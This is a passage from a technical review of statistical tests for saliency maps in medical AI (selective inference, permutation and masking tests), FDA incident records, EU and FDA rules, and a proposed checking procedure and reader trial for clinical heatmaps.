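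Each shuffle moves whole maps, so smooth noise produces large clusters in the shuffled data as well. Recording only the largest cluster from each shuffle corrects for the number of places where a cluster could have appeared. But the result applies to the whole cluster and doesn't show that every pixel in it differs between the groups.

It also applies to the groups, not to individual patients, who each have only one map. *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) reports that a permutation test on single images failed to keep the false positive rate at 5%.

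The null hypothesis, that the maps of both groups come from the same distribution, can be false just because the network gives patients higher scores. In many convolutional networks, a higher score also means a stronger class activation map. With enough patients, the test will find a difference somewhere, even if the network relies only on an artifact. The researchers would then have shown only that the network can tell the groups apart, which they already knew from its accuracy.

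The test can wrongly mark a suppressor variable, depending on the map. In the two-electrode example from the theory section, integrated gradients scores the eye electrode at −4/9 times its reading. The reading has no relation to the disease, so the scores have the same distribution in patients and healthy people, and the test would rarely mark the electrode. In the XOR example, the gradient at the third electrode tends to be larger in patients than in healthy people, so with enough maps the test would mark that electrode. Rescaling each map to its own maximum can also lead the test to mark the eye electrode in the two-electrode example, because the eye electrode's rescaled score then depends on the temple electrode's score.

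### The selective p-value

With a single scan, the bias comes from using the same data to choose the region and to test it. Noise that happens to resemble a tumour leads the network to highlight a region, and the same noise then makes that region look unusual in the test. Miwa and colleagues corrected for this with selective inference, which compares the test result only with results from possible scans that would have led to the same region being chosen.

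They treat the patient's scan $X$ and the scan $R$ of a healthy person as fixed but unknown signals plus Gaussian noise, which has the same variance in every pixel and is independent between pixels:

$$X = s + \varepsilon, \qquad R = r + \varepsilon', \qquad \varepsilon, \varepsilon' \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The highlighted region $M$ contains the pixels whose saliency score reaches a fixed threshold $\tau$. Under the null hypothesis, the average signal in $M$ is the same in both scans. The test uses the difference in average brightness:

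$$T = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} (X_i - R_i)$$

If someone had chosen $M$ before seeing the scan, $T$ would follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2\sigma^2/|M|$ under the null hypothesis. With $\sigma = 1$ and a region of 50 pixels, the standard deviation is 0.2, so a difference of 0.5 is 2.5 standard deviations from zero and has a p-value of 0.012. This is the naive p-value, and it is usually too small because the network selected the region partly based on its appearance.

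The selective p-value takes into account only scans on which the network would have highlighted exactly the same region. There are far too many such scans to explore, since every pixel can vary. Miwa and colleagues therefore also hold everything except $T$ constant, which leaves a line of possible scans. For each possible difference $z$, the pixels in the region are

$$X_i(z) = X_i + \frac{z - T}{2}, \qquad R_i(z) = R_i - \frac{z - T}{2}$$

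and all the other pixels keep their values. At $z = T$ these are the real scans. A larger $z$ makes the region brighter in the patient's scan and darker in the reference.

Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of values of $z$ for which the network still highlights exactly $M$. Under the null hypothesis, $T$ then follows a truncated normal distribution, meaning a normal distribution with everything outside $\mathcal{Z}$ cut away. The selective p-value is

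$$p = P\bigl(|Z| \ge |T| \;\big|\; Z \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr), \qquad Z \sim N\!\left(0, \frac{2\sigma^2}{|M|}\right)$$

Imagine a crude network that highlights the region of 50 pixels whenever its average brightness in the patient's scan is at least 0.3. Suppose that this average is 0.35, and that the reference has −0.15 in the same place. The difference is 0.5, as before. Along the line, the patient's average is $0.1 + z/2$, so the network highlights the region as long as $z$ is at least 0.4. The selective p-value is

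$$\frac{P(Z \ge 0.5)}{P(Z \ge 0.4)} = \frac{0.0062}{0.0228} = 0.27$$

So a difference of 0.5 is unremarkable given that the network highlighted the region. A truly bright region still passes the test. If the averages are 0.6 and −0.2, the difference is 0.8, the network highlights the region when $z \geq 0.2$, and the selective p-value is 0.0002.

For a real network, finding $\mathcal{Z}$ is the difficult part. Miwa and colleagues use the fact that convolutions, max-pooling and the ReLU activation function are all piecewise linear, as are their combinations. Each pixel's saliency score along the line therefore consists of straight pieces $\kappa z + \rho$, and a piece that crosses the threshold $\tau$ does so at $z = (\tau - \rho)/\kappa$. Their algorithm goes through the pieces in turn, checks whether the region is still exactly $M$, and collects the intervals where it is. A simpler method,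 called over-conditioning, also requires every unit in the network to stay active or inactive as it was for the real scan. This method is also valid, but it discards part of $\mathcal{Z}$ and so detects fewer real differences.

If the assumptions about the noise hold, a selective p-value falls below 0.05 in exactly 5% of cases where the null hypothesis is true, regardless of how well the network was trained. Miwa and colleagues also give a version of the test whose null hypothesis is that the signals are equal in every pixel of the region. This version can detect a lesion with a bright rim and a dark centre, which a test of the difference in averages could miss.

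### Results on noise and on brain scans

Miwa and colleagues first tested their method on images of pure noise, using 1,000 pairs at each of four sizes from 64 to 4,096 pixels. The selective test kept false positives at the 5% level, while the naive test exceeded it. The Bonferroni correction also stayed within 5%, but it must account for every region the network could have chosen, and an image with $n$ pixels has $2^n$ of them. Even with 64 pixels, a region would have to differ by about 9.5 standard deviations to be significant. In images with an added bright patch, the selective test detected more of the patches than Bonferroni or over-conditioning.

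On the tumour-free brain scan described at the beginning, the naive p-value was 0.00 and the selective one 0.43. On another scan without a tumour, they were 0.00 and 0.78. For two scans with tumours, the selective p-values were about 0.0002 and 0.0015. These four scans are only examples. Miwa and colleagues had, by their figures, 50 scans of each kind left for the demonstration, but they do not report how many gave a significant result.

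The null hypothesis is also so strict that it will be false even when neither person has a tumour, because anatomy varies between healthy brains and changes the average signal in a region. With $\sigma = 1$ and a region of 5,000 pixels, the standard deviation of $T$ is 0.02, so an anatomical difference of 0.1 is five standard deviations. The test would then correctly reject the null hypothesis, but the highlight would still be false because the region contains no tumour.

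Counting the differences between healthy people as noise would violate the assumption of independent pixels, because anatomy varies in whole patches. Scanner noise and image processing can also cause correlations. If every pair of pixels in a 50-pixel region has a correlation of just 0.1, the variance of the region's average is 5.9 times as large as the test assumes. A test at the 5% level then gives false positives 42% of the time, even for a region fixed in advance.

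The problem is worse in an EEG or ECG, where each value resembles the one before it. If the correlation between successive values is 0.9 and decays exponentially with distance, the average over a long stretch has about 19 times the variance it would have if the values were independent, as the test assumes. This raises the false positive rate to about 65%.

### Attention maps, EEG and pathology slides

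Later versions of the selective test allow for correlated noise if researchers know its covariance or can estimate it from other recordings. Shiraishi and colleagues adapted the test to vision transformers, whose attention scores measure how heavily the network weights each patch of the image. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) applies the test to EEG, and *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) applies it to microscope slides of tissue. The papers come from overlapping groups of researchers in Japan, and each changes the null hypothesis.

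| Test | Data | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Miwa and colleagues | Brain scans | The region has the same average signal as the same region in a healthy person's scan |
| Shiraishi and colleagues | Brain scans | The average signal is the same inside and outside the region |
| Nishino and colleagues | EEG | The average signal is the same in the highest-scored and the lowest-scored parts |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Tissue slides | The patch has the same signal as a similar patch of normal tissue |

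#### Attention maps

Attention scores involve exponentials, so they aren't piecewise linear, and nobody can calculate exactly where they cross the threshold. Shiraishi and colleagues instead move along the line in small steps, which get smaller where a score comes close to the threshold. They prove that the error vanishes as the smallest step shrinks, but they choose the steps by rules of thumb. In simulations, the test's false positive rate stayed at the 5% level. On a brain scan without a tumour, the naive p-value was 0.000 and the selective one 0.801.

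The null hypothesis that the region is as bright as the rest of the image is almost never true of a brain scan, because fluid, grey matter and white matter differ in brightness and the area outside the region includes the black background. A p-value of 0.801 means only that, given how the network chose the region, the difference was too small to stand out from the noise. Conversely, a very precise test could find a significant difference for a region made up entirely of healthy white matter.

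Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues extended the approach to time-series data in a follow-up paper, *Statistical Test for Attention in Transformers for Images and Time Series* (2026).

#### EEG

Nishino and colleagues used recordings of 55 people who looked for targets in a rapid series of pictures. A target evokes a positive shift in voltage, called the P300, about a third of a second later. The researchers cut one second of signal from each of 28 electrodes into ten segments, which gave 280 parts, and trained a network that links neighbouring electrodes and successive segments. They rescaled each saliency map to run from 0 to 1, then compared the parts that scored above 0.7 with those that scored below 0.3.

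The selective test can account for this rescaling. Selective p-values were generally small after target pictures and large after other pictures, while naive p-values tended to be small after both. (One sentence in the paper states the selective result backwards, but the examples are clear.) Comparing parts of one recording also avoids the need for a healthy person with the same anatomy.

Because the test compares average voltages, it can miss a change in a brain rhythm. Each segment lasts a tenth of a second, in which a 10 Hz rhythm completes exactly one cycle and averages to zero. A network could correctly highlight a burst of this rhythm, and the test would show no difference. A blink causes a large shift in voltage, so a highlighted blink would easily pass the test. Nishino and colleagues left out the four electrodes nearest the eyes, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it,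 because blinks also reach other electrodes.

The only correlated noise in their simulations is mild, with a correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring parts. Volume conduction makes the signals at real electrodes much more strongly correlated. For the real recordings, the researchers estimated the covariance from the responses to non-target pictures, so ordinary brain activity counts as noise, as it should in a test of the response to a target. The test's false positive rate also stayed close to the chosen significance level with five types of slightly non-Gaussian noise, but muscle bursts and loose electrodes probably depart much further from a Gaussian distribution.

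#### Pathology slides

A digital slide of tissue is so large that software cuts it into patches. Pathologists often label only the whole slide as tumour or normal, so the network has to learn which patches matter. Hashimoto and colleagues tested the patches that received high attention scores. To account for the variety of normal tissue, they compared each patch with one of the three most similar normal patches in a collection of 1,009.

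Here the selection can bias the naive test in either direction. Choosing a patch for its high attention score favours unusual patches, which makes the difference from normal tissue look larger, while choosing a similar reference makes it look smaller. In most of the simulations the choice of reference had the larger effect, so the naive test gave too few false positives. When the researchers raised the attention threshold so high that only about one in 10,000 normal patches passed, the naive test gave far too many false positives. The selective test's false positive rate stayed close to 5% in both situations.

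On real slides of lymph nodes, some of which contained breast cancer, the results were as follows.

| Share of high-attention patches that differed significantly | Selective test | Over-conditioning | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal slides (297 patches) | 3.7% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Tumour slides (1,962 patches) | 57.0% | 46.8% | 11.7% |

This is better evidence than a few selected scans. The test removed all but 11 of the 297 highlighted patches on normal slides, but it also removed 43% of those on tumour slides. Some of the patches removed from tumour slides were probably normal tissue next to a tumour, and others may have been tumour tissue that the test missed. Hashimoto and colleagues had outlines of the tumours but used them only for display, so the 57% of patches that remained isn't a detection rate.

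The result also depends heavily on the noise estimate. The researchers described each patch by 192 numbers and assumed that the noise in them was independent and equally strong. They estimated its standard deviation from 11 normal slides, but their proofs assume that it is known. Small errors in this estimate add up over 192 numbers. If the true standard deviation is 10% above the estimate, a test of two patches fixed in advance gives about 60% false positives instead of 5%. If it is 10% below, the test almost never finds anything. The 3.7% on normal slides suggests that the estimate was about right on average, but it may have been too high for some slides and too low for others.

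### Testing whether the model depends on a region

The selective tests compare brightness, voltage or other features of the recording. They use the network only to choose which region to test, so a significant result doesn't show that the network relied on what makes the region different. Other tests directly examine whether the network depends on the region.

#### Conditional randomization

A conditional randomization test is a masking test with realistic replacements. It replaces the values in the region with random ones, drawn from the region's distribution conditional on the rest of the recording, and compares the model's performance on the real data with its performance on many such copies. The null hypothesis is that the region contains no information about the diagnosis beyond what the rest of the recording provides. If the model performs better on the real data than on each of 99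 copies, the p-value is 1/100.

In the two-electrode example, the eye electrode is the suppressor. Given a temple reading of $x_1$, the eye reading is normally distributed with a mean of $0.8\,x_1$ and a variance of 1.8. Replacing the real eye readings with draws from this distribution raises the model's mean squared error from 0.44 to 1.16. With a reasonable number of recordings, the test will therefore mark the eye electrode as significant. The test is right to reject its null hypothesis, but the result isn't evidence of disease near the eye.

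Replacement values are easy to generate for two electrodes, but a scan requires a second model that can fill in a missing patch with the full range of plausible tissue. If this model always fills in slightly blurred tissue, the network may react to the blur, and the test will show a dependence that doesn't exist.

#### Single patients

Miwa and colleagues describe a test of this kind that Burns, Thomason and Tansey proposed in 2020. It compares the model's output for a case with the outputs expected if part of the input were replaced with other values. To keep the number of tests manageable, Burns and colleagues considered only regions chosen by an expert or by object-detection software. Miwa and colleagues object that this brings back selection bias, because the expert or software chooses the regions by looking at the image.

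The two-electrode example supports this objection. With readings of −1 at the temple and −2 at the eye, the model's output is 0.33. Replacing the eye reading gives outputs with a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.60, so the p-value is 0.37. In a linear model, this p-value depends only on how unusual the eye reading is, given the temple reading. An expert who picks out the odd-looking parts of a recording therefore picks those with small p-values. Fixing the regions in advance, such as six zones of the lungs, avoids this bias, and a Bonferroni correction for only six tests reduces power only slightly.

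The same example shows that a small p-value doesn't indicate a strong dependence. If the eye electrode's weight were a thousand times smaller, both the shift in the output and its spread would shrink by the same factor, and the p-value would still be 0.37. Anyone who reports such a test should also report how much the output changed.

#### Shapley-based tests

One can test each of an input's contributions separately, rather than averaging them over all the sets of other inputs that could already be known, as SHAP does. The eye electrode has only two contributions to test. Its reading has no correlation with the brain signal when nothing else is known, but a correlation of −0.67 when the temple reading is known, which would usually be highly significant with 30 recordings.

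This pattern is more informative than a single averaged score, because an input that matters only in combination with others may be a suppressor. It doesn't prove that the input is one, since the two electrodes that carry the signal in the XOR example also have no relation to the diagnosis on their own. The number of sets also doubles with each additional region, so 20 regions give 524,288 tests for each region. Researchers therefore have to choose a few sets and correct for the number they test.

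#### Dead salmons and null models

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon into an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for multiple testing, the analysis found "active" spots in its brain. In 2025, critics cited this result to argue that research on interpreting neural networks also needs null models. An explanation has little value if the same method gives an equally convincing one for a network that has learned nothing.

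The model-randomization test is a simple version of this idea. A more demanding null model is a network trained on shuffled diagnoses, which learns only chance patterns. Researchers could measure how much of the colour falls on a particular region in the real network's map, and compare that with the maps from a set of these null networks. They need at least 19 null networks to reach a p-value of 0.05, since the smallest possible value with $B$ null networks is $1/(B+1)$. Training that many large networks can take a lot of computation.

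This comparison can reveal highlights caused by the shape of the input, overfitting or the display. But shuffling the diagnoses also breaks the link between the diagnosis and any artifact. In the brain-computer interface experiments by Trocellier and colleagues, the response to the arrow on the screen would have remained highlighted in the real network and disappeared in most of the null networks, so this artifact would have passed the test as a genuine finding.

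### False highlights with small p-values

An electrode that comes loose during a recording causes a real change in voltage. The signal then differs from a healthy person's, and the selective test correctly rejects its null hypothesis. The same applies to a letter on a radiograph or an unusual stain on a slide. Hashimoto and colleagues used slides from only one of the two hospitals in their dataset, partly because the hospitals stain and prepare tissue differently. If the test slides had come from one hospital and the normal reference patches from the other, normal tissue in the test slides might well have differed significantly from those patches. A better estimate of the random noise wouldn't help, because the difference is systematic.

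Suppressors easily pass tests of repeatability. With 200 recordings, the eye electrode's weight of −0.44 has a standard error of about 0.035, so it will be clearly different from zero in nearly every sample. *Regularizing attention scores with bootstrapping* (Chung and Laletin, 2026) proposes making attention scores more reliable by bootstrapping, which usually means repeating an analysis on data redrawn at random. Such methods can remove scores that vary by chance, but a network that always uses the eye electrode to cancel blinks will give it a steady score, which bootstrapping is unlikely to remove.

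The selective test is more likely to detect a suppressor, but this depends on what the researchers count as noise. Suppose the eye electrode reads −4 during a blink and the healthy reference reads 0. If the researchers estimated the noise from recordings that include blinks, its variance at this electrode is 5, and a test of this electrode alone, without the correction for selection, gives a p-value of 0.21. If they used clean recordings, the variance is 1 and the same test gives a p-value of 0.005. Removing blinks before estimating the noise would therefore make the test worse at identifying blinks as noise, even though it sounds like good practice.

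Even when all the assumptions hold, a p-value below 0.05 doesn't mean that the highlight is probably real. Imagine a screening of 1,000 people, ten of whom have a tumour, with software that highlights a region on every scan. Suppose the test accepts 5% of the regions in healthy people and 60% of those on tumours. It would accept about 50 false highlights and six real ones. The test would remove about 940 false highlights, but about nine out of ten of the highlights that remain would still be false.

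The hospital could apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the 1,000 p-values to limit this share to 5%. But if it accepted six regions, each would need a p-value of 0.0003 or less, and many regions containing real tumours would not meet that threshold.

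## Clinical use: incident records, rules and a checking procedure

None of the analyses of incident records discussed here describes an injury or death caused by a misleading saliency map. This is only weak evidence that such harm doesn't happen, because the records have no category for it.

### What the incident reports contain

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical devices and collects reports about them in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again.

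Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on a set of 823 AI devices. Two products account for 63% of the reports: a system that identifies bacteria (319) and a blood glucose monitor (275). (The paper also attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but the counts in its own table don't allow more than 82%.)

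Very few of the reports concern products that might show a saliency map. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) lists ten FDA product codes for software that helps clinicians detect or diagnose disease on images. Only one of these codes appears in the table by Babic and colleagues, and it has two reports. It covers triage software, which moves urgent cases to the front of the queue and doesn't mark findings on the image. None of the 943 reports therefore falls under a code for software that marks lesions, although some products with more general imaging codes may display maps.

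The reports also omit much of the information needed to trace an error. All 943 lack the location of the event, 73% don't show whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% have no date. The categories can mislead too. Two reports are classified as deaths, but the text of neither indicates that the device was involved. Another report, classified as an injury, describes a heart analysis that missed a serious problem, but the manufacturer later found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

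Similar counts from other researchers don't fill the gap. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports on 36 devices, including 30 of injuries and one of a death. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite an analysis of 266 reports, 16% of which described actual harm. They note that such reports rarely separate the AI from the hardware, the data transfer and the user, and that nobody knows how often people used the devices without incident.

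A sinus-surgery navigation system shows how little a raw count can prove. According to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports about the system in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI, and has received at least 100 since. The increase deserves an investigation. But without the number of operations and a finding about the cause of each event, it doesn't show that the AI was responsible. (The system guides instruments and has nothing to do with saliency maps.)

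### Why a false highlight rarely becomes a report

Suppose a false highlight on a lung scan leads a radiologist to order a biopsy, which finds no cancer. Many biopsies find no cancer, and the patient is likely to be relieved, so nobody has an obvious reason to file a report. If the highlight instead draws the radiologist's attention away from a real nodule, somebody may discover the nodule a year later, and the miss will look like an ordinary oversight. Unless the hospital stored the saliency map, nobody can check what it highlighted.

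The software may not have malfunctioned in the ordinary sense either. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out not to have it. One can't call that a malfunction, because the prediction also implies a 20% chance of no disease. Only results from many patients can show that the probabilities are wrong. Similarly, when a map highlights healthy tissue, the software has still calculated the scores as intended, and one false highlight doesn't show whether the rate of false highlights is 1% or 50%.

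Clinicians can also start ignoring a feature that doesn't help them. Babic and colleagues note that this would hide the problem, because people don't usually report a device just for being useless.

A hospital could learn more by storing every output and comparing it with what the clinician then did. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of this sort on a language model's recommendations at 16 clinics in Kenya. Reviewers judged that the model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days. Researchers could likewise compare the regions highlighted in saliency maps with the findings in the radiologist's report, though a match alone wouldn't prove that the map influenced the radiologist.

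### Heatmaps and evidence in authorized products

It is unclear how many authorized products display saliency maps. McNamara and colleagues examined 104 image-reading products that the FDA cleared between January 2016 and October 2023, 59% of which were triage software. The products that offered an explanation usually showed a location, but the researchers counted boxes and heatmaps together. A heatmap can also come from a network trained on outlined lesions, in which case it isn't a saliency map in the usual sense. The researchers did not include ECG or EEG software.

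Public documents often lack evidence for AI medical devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 505 of 903 devices had a clinical performance study, 218 had none, and the information was missing for 180. Even a good study of this kind may only show that the device gives accurate answers, which is little evidence that its saliency maps are reliable.

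Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical study, 7.8% for those without one and 7.2% for those with missing information. The difference shrinks after adjusting for other characteristics, such as whether the device includes hardware. For a typical device with no reported problems, Ren and colleagues estimated a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one, but the uncertainty around each estimate is much larger than the gap between them.

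The most common problems among recalled devices concerned how people used them, followed by software operation and unexpected output. A misread saliency map could fit any of these categories. Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance* describes 182 recall events involving 60 of 950 devices, mostly because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and a misread map could fit there too. Finding out whether any of the recalls involved a map would require reading the individual notices.

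### What the rules ask for

Under the EU AI Act, AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's approval. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must include information that helps explain the output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are able to interpret the output correctly, using any interpretation tools available, to disregard it, and to remain aware of automation bias.

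These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and to December 2, 2027 for the separate list of high-risk uses.

Neither article mentions saliency maps or specifies a test for them. A manufacturer could comply with the wording of Article 13 by supplying a map, even though the experiments with clinicians suggest that a map can fail to prevent the over-reliance covered by Article 14. More general duties to manage risks and test the system may still apply to a misleading map, but the manufacturer decides how to test it.

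FDA guidance consists of recommendations. In its January 2025 draft on AI-enabled device software, the agency asks manufacturers to explain the model's output, performance and limits to users. Its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, covers software that is exempt from device regulation. To qualify, software must let health professionals review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images or signals such as ECGs can't qualify, even if it includes a saliency map. Neither document appears to set a specific test for saliency maps.

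Researchers at the FDA have proposed one way to fill this gap. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, would test a map in four stages:

1. Consistency: similar images should get similar maps.
2. Plausibility: the map should match what experts have marked.
3. Fidelity: the map should reflect how the model works.
4. Usefulness: the map should help clinicians do their task better or faster.

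Only maps that pass the first three stages would go on to tests with clinicians, which saves their time. The paper does not represent FDA policy. It doesn't set a pass mark for any stage, because the right threshold depends on the task.

Lago and colleagues demonstrated the first three stages on 150 computer-generated mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. They compared two relatives of class activation mapping. When they lowered the X-ray dose or rotated the image, the maps changed noticeably but the model's accuracy remained stable. One of the rotations was 50 degrees, which is a large change. Their measure of plausibility compares the map with a known lesion, so it doesn't measure how often the 75 lesion-free images received a highlight, which is the most important number for the risk of false findings.

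### Before the map reaches a clinician

The checking procedure below combines the tests from earlier sections. No study has evaluated the whole sequence, so its effect on diagnostic errors is unknown.

The manufacturer should first write down what a highlight is supposed to mean. It could mean that the region influenced the model's output, differs from healthy tissue, or shows the disease. Each claim needs different evidence. Retraining and masking tests can assess influence, statistical tests can assess whether the region differs from healthy tissue, and comparisons with experts' outlines can assess whether it shows the disease. For instance, a map that highlights a suppressor variable can correctly show what influenced the model but be wrong as a map of the disease.

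Clinicians may assume the strongest meaning of a highlight unless told otherwise. In the interview study *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a radiologist said that the heatmap shows "where AI is suspicious" and that this boosts his confidence. Lago and colleagues suggest a card for each explanation method, listing its intended users, task, limits and known failure cases. The card could begin with what a highlight means.

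The next step is to count highlights on recordings that contain no disease. If none of 300 normal recordings gets a highlight, the true rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate $p$ at which a result of none in 300 would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

This gives a $p$ of about 1%. To show that the rate is below 5%, 59 normal recordings without a highlight would be enough.

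The calculation assumes that the recordings are independent, so they should come from 300 different people. Three hundred segments of one person's EEG mostly show how the software handles that person. The tester also has to set the highlighting threshold before the test. If she raises it until none of the 300 recordings has a highlight, she needs another 300 recordings to check the result.

Pure noise is easier to obtain than confirmed normal recordings, and testing with it quickly shows whether a display rescales every map to its own maximum. But a network may react quite differently to pure noise than to a patient's signal, so a clean result on noise doesn't replace the test on normal recordings. These recordings should include the effects of things common in the clinic, such as blinks, loose electrodes, pacemakers and old scars, because unusually clean recordings will make the false highlight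 rate look too low.

Some software draws a saliency map only when the model flags a disease, so false highlights need to be counted both as a share of normal scans and as a share of false alarms. Suppose the model wrongly flags 15 of 300 normal scans and highlights a region on each. Misleading highlights then appear on 5% of normal scans but on 100% of false alarms, so clinicians can never recognize a false alarm by the absence of a highlight.

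The manufacturer should then retrain the model several times and compare the maps, and repeat the comparison using a model with random weights and one trained on shuffled diagnoses. *Signal or noise?* also calls for task-specific sanity checks. Most hospitals have neither the training data nor the weights needed to do this themselves, so they would have to ask for the results before buying the software.

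### Testing regions, and the findings missed in exchange

A statistical test can then decide which regions to display for each patient. The benefit depends heavily on how common the disease is. If $\pi$ is the share of patients who have the disease, $s$ the share of diseased cases with a highlight and $f$ the share of healthy cases with one, the share of highlights that occur in diseased patients is

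$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

The rates in this example are all invented. Of 2,000 patients, 5% have the disease, and the software highlights 80% of diseased and 20% of healthy cases. In the second row of the table, the test removes three quarters of the false highlights without removing any true ones. In the third, it also removes some of the true ones, which is more realistic.

| Highlighted cases (diseased / healthy) | True highlights | False highlights | Share true | Diseased patients without a highlight |
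|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 80 | 380 | 17% | 20 |
| 80% / 5% | 80 | 95 | 46% | 20 |
| 60% / 5% | 60 | 95 | 39% | 40 |

Even after a fairly strict test, most highlights are false. The table also overstates the share of true highlights, because it counts every highlight in a diseased patient as true, although some will be in the wrong place. In a test set where half the patients have the disease, 80% of the highlights would be true without any statistical test, so a manufacturer's figures from such a set can make the maps look far more trustworthy than they will be in screening.

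With the more realistic version of the test, the software shows 285 fewer false highlights and 20 fewer true ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how clinicians use the highlights. Suppose a radiologist finds 90% of cancers that are highlighted and 70% of those that aren't. Losing 20 true highlights would make her miss four more cancers. If one in 50 false highlights leads to an unnecessary biopsy, removing 285 of them would prevent about six biopsies. Most patients would probably not accept four more missed cancers to avoid six biopsies. If one in five false highlights led to a biopsy, the change would prevent 57 biopsies, and the decision would be harder.

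A test is most likely to remove true highlights on faint and small lesions, which are the ones a radiologist is most likely to miss without help. Losing a highlight on an obvious tumour would do little harm, because the highlight adds little.

The number of missed patients rises further if the radiologist treats the absence of a highlight as an all-clear. If she then finds only 60% of the diseased cases that have no highlight, instead of 70%, the stricter test causes six additional misses instead of four. A manufacturer should therefore choose the significance level by comparing the two kinds of error for the disease in question. The usual 5% has no special justification here. If the disease is dangerous and the follow-up test is harmless, such as a second ultrasound scan, it may be better to tolerate more false highlights.

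### Checks at each hospital

A hospital should repeat the count of highlights on its own recordings, because its scanners, patients and sources of noise may differ from the manufacturer's. Chapagai and colleagues found that thresholds chosen at one site worked badly at another, even when the model still ranked patients well. With thresholds chosen at the NIH, their convolutional network detected 42% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) there but less than 1% at Stanford, where its AUROC for edema was still 0.83. A threshold for highlights could fail similarly and produce far too many highlights or almost none.

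Chapagai and colleagues recommend re-tuning the model's thresholds on a local sample before use. They think a hospital should use its labelled cases for this rather than for calibrating the maps. Counting false highlights on normal recordings takes few labelled cases away from re-tuning, because the hospital needs confirmed normal cases for both.

A new software version needs another round of checks because it may contain a retrained model. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorized radiology AI devices had received version updates.

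If the maps fail the count on normal recordings or the comparison of retrained models, the hospital should switch them off for everyone. The model's output can remain if it is accurate enough, since a bad map doesn't make the output wrong. If a map fails the statistical test for one patient, the software should hide the region and state that it found no reliable location, which doesn't rule out disease. An experiment would have to test whether clinicians read this sentence or take the missing colour as reassurance anyway.

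Chapagai and colleagues found that the model's confidence is a better choice than its maps for continuous monitoring. A hospital could have someone review low-confidence flags first and watch for changes in their number. But high confidence doesn't prove that a flag is correct, and it can't show whether a highlight is in the right place.

A sudden change in the maps can still be a useful warning that the images have changed in some way. For five of the six findings tested, the convolutional network's maps were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford than at the NIH. The change alone doesn't show whether the diagnoses have become less accurate, so someone would have to check a sample of cases.

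### A reader trial with deliberately wrong maps

The last step is a reader study that measures how false highlights affect diagnoses. Lago and colleagues suggest comparing clinicians' performance with and without the explanation. This can show whether the maps help on average, but if most of the maps are good, it reveals little about the effect of a wrong one. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend giving clinicians incorrect advice to test how much they rely on it. For saliency maps, this means changing the map while keeping the model's output the same. Otherwise, one can't tell whether the clinician followed the map or the prediction.

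A trial could assign radiologists at random to one of four displays:

- the model's output alone
- the output with the ordinary saliency map
- the output with a map that shows only regions that passed the checks
- the output with a map that is sometimes deliberately wrong.

All the radiologists would read the same scans with the same outputs. In the last group, perhaps a quarter of the maps, chosen at random, would be wrong, because if all of them were wrong, readers would notice after a few cases and ignore the rest. On a healthy scan, a wrong map would highlight a plausible piece of normal tissue. On a scan with a lesion, it would highlight a place away from the lesion, to test whether the colour distracts the reader from it. The researchers would compare this group's readings of the scans with wrong maps to the other groups' readings of the same scans.

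The outputs should include enough correct and incorrect ones to analyze each group separately. The radiograph experiment by Senoner and colleagues had five incorrect outputs, which was too few. Most of the scans should also come from healthy people, as in screening.

Radiologists should mark the spot they consider suspicious and say what they would do next. Researchers can then see whether the marked spot lies on the false highlight. The trial should report missed lesions and false alarms separately, along with reading time. For the group that sees only checked regions, researchers should also look at lesions without a highlight to see whether radiologists treat a blank map as a sign that nothing is wrong.

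Such a trial needs many readings. Suppose radiologists raise a false alarm on 10% of healthy scans with the output alone and on 15% when a false highlight is present. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level, the researchers need about 680 readings of healthy scans in each condition. If only a quarter of the maps in the last group are wrong, that group needs about 2,700 readings of healthy scans, or 68 for each of 40 radiologists. The required number would be higher because readings by the same radiologist, or of the same scan, are not independent.

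Experiments of this kind are feasible. Lago and colleagues cite one in which readers became less accurate when shown deliberately wrong computer marks. Researchers running a new trial should use old scans with known diagnoses, so that no patient is at risk, and tell the radiologists beforehand that some of the information may be wrong. This warning could make the radiologists more careful than they would be at work, and the trial would then underestimate the harm.
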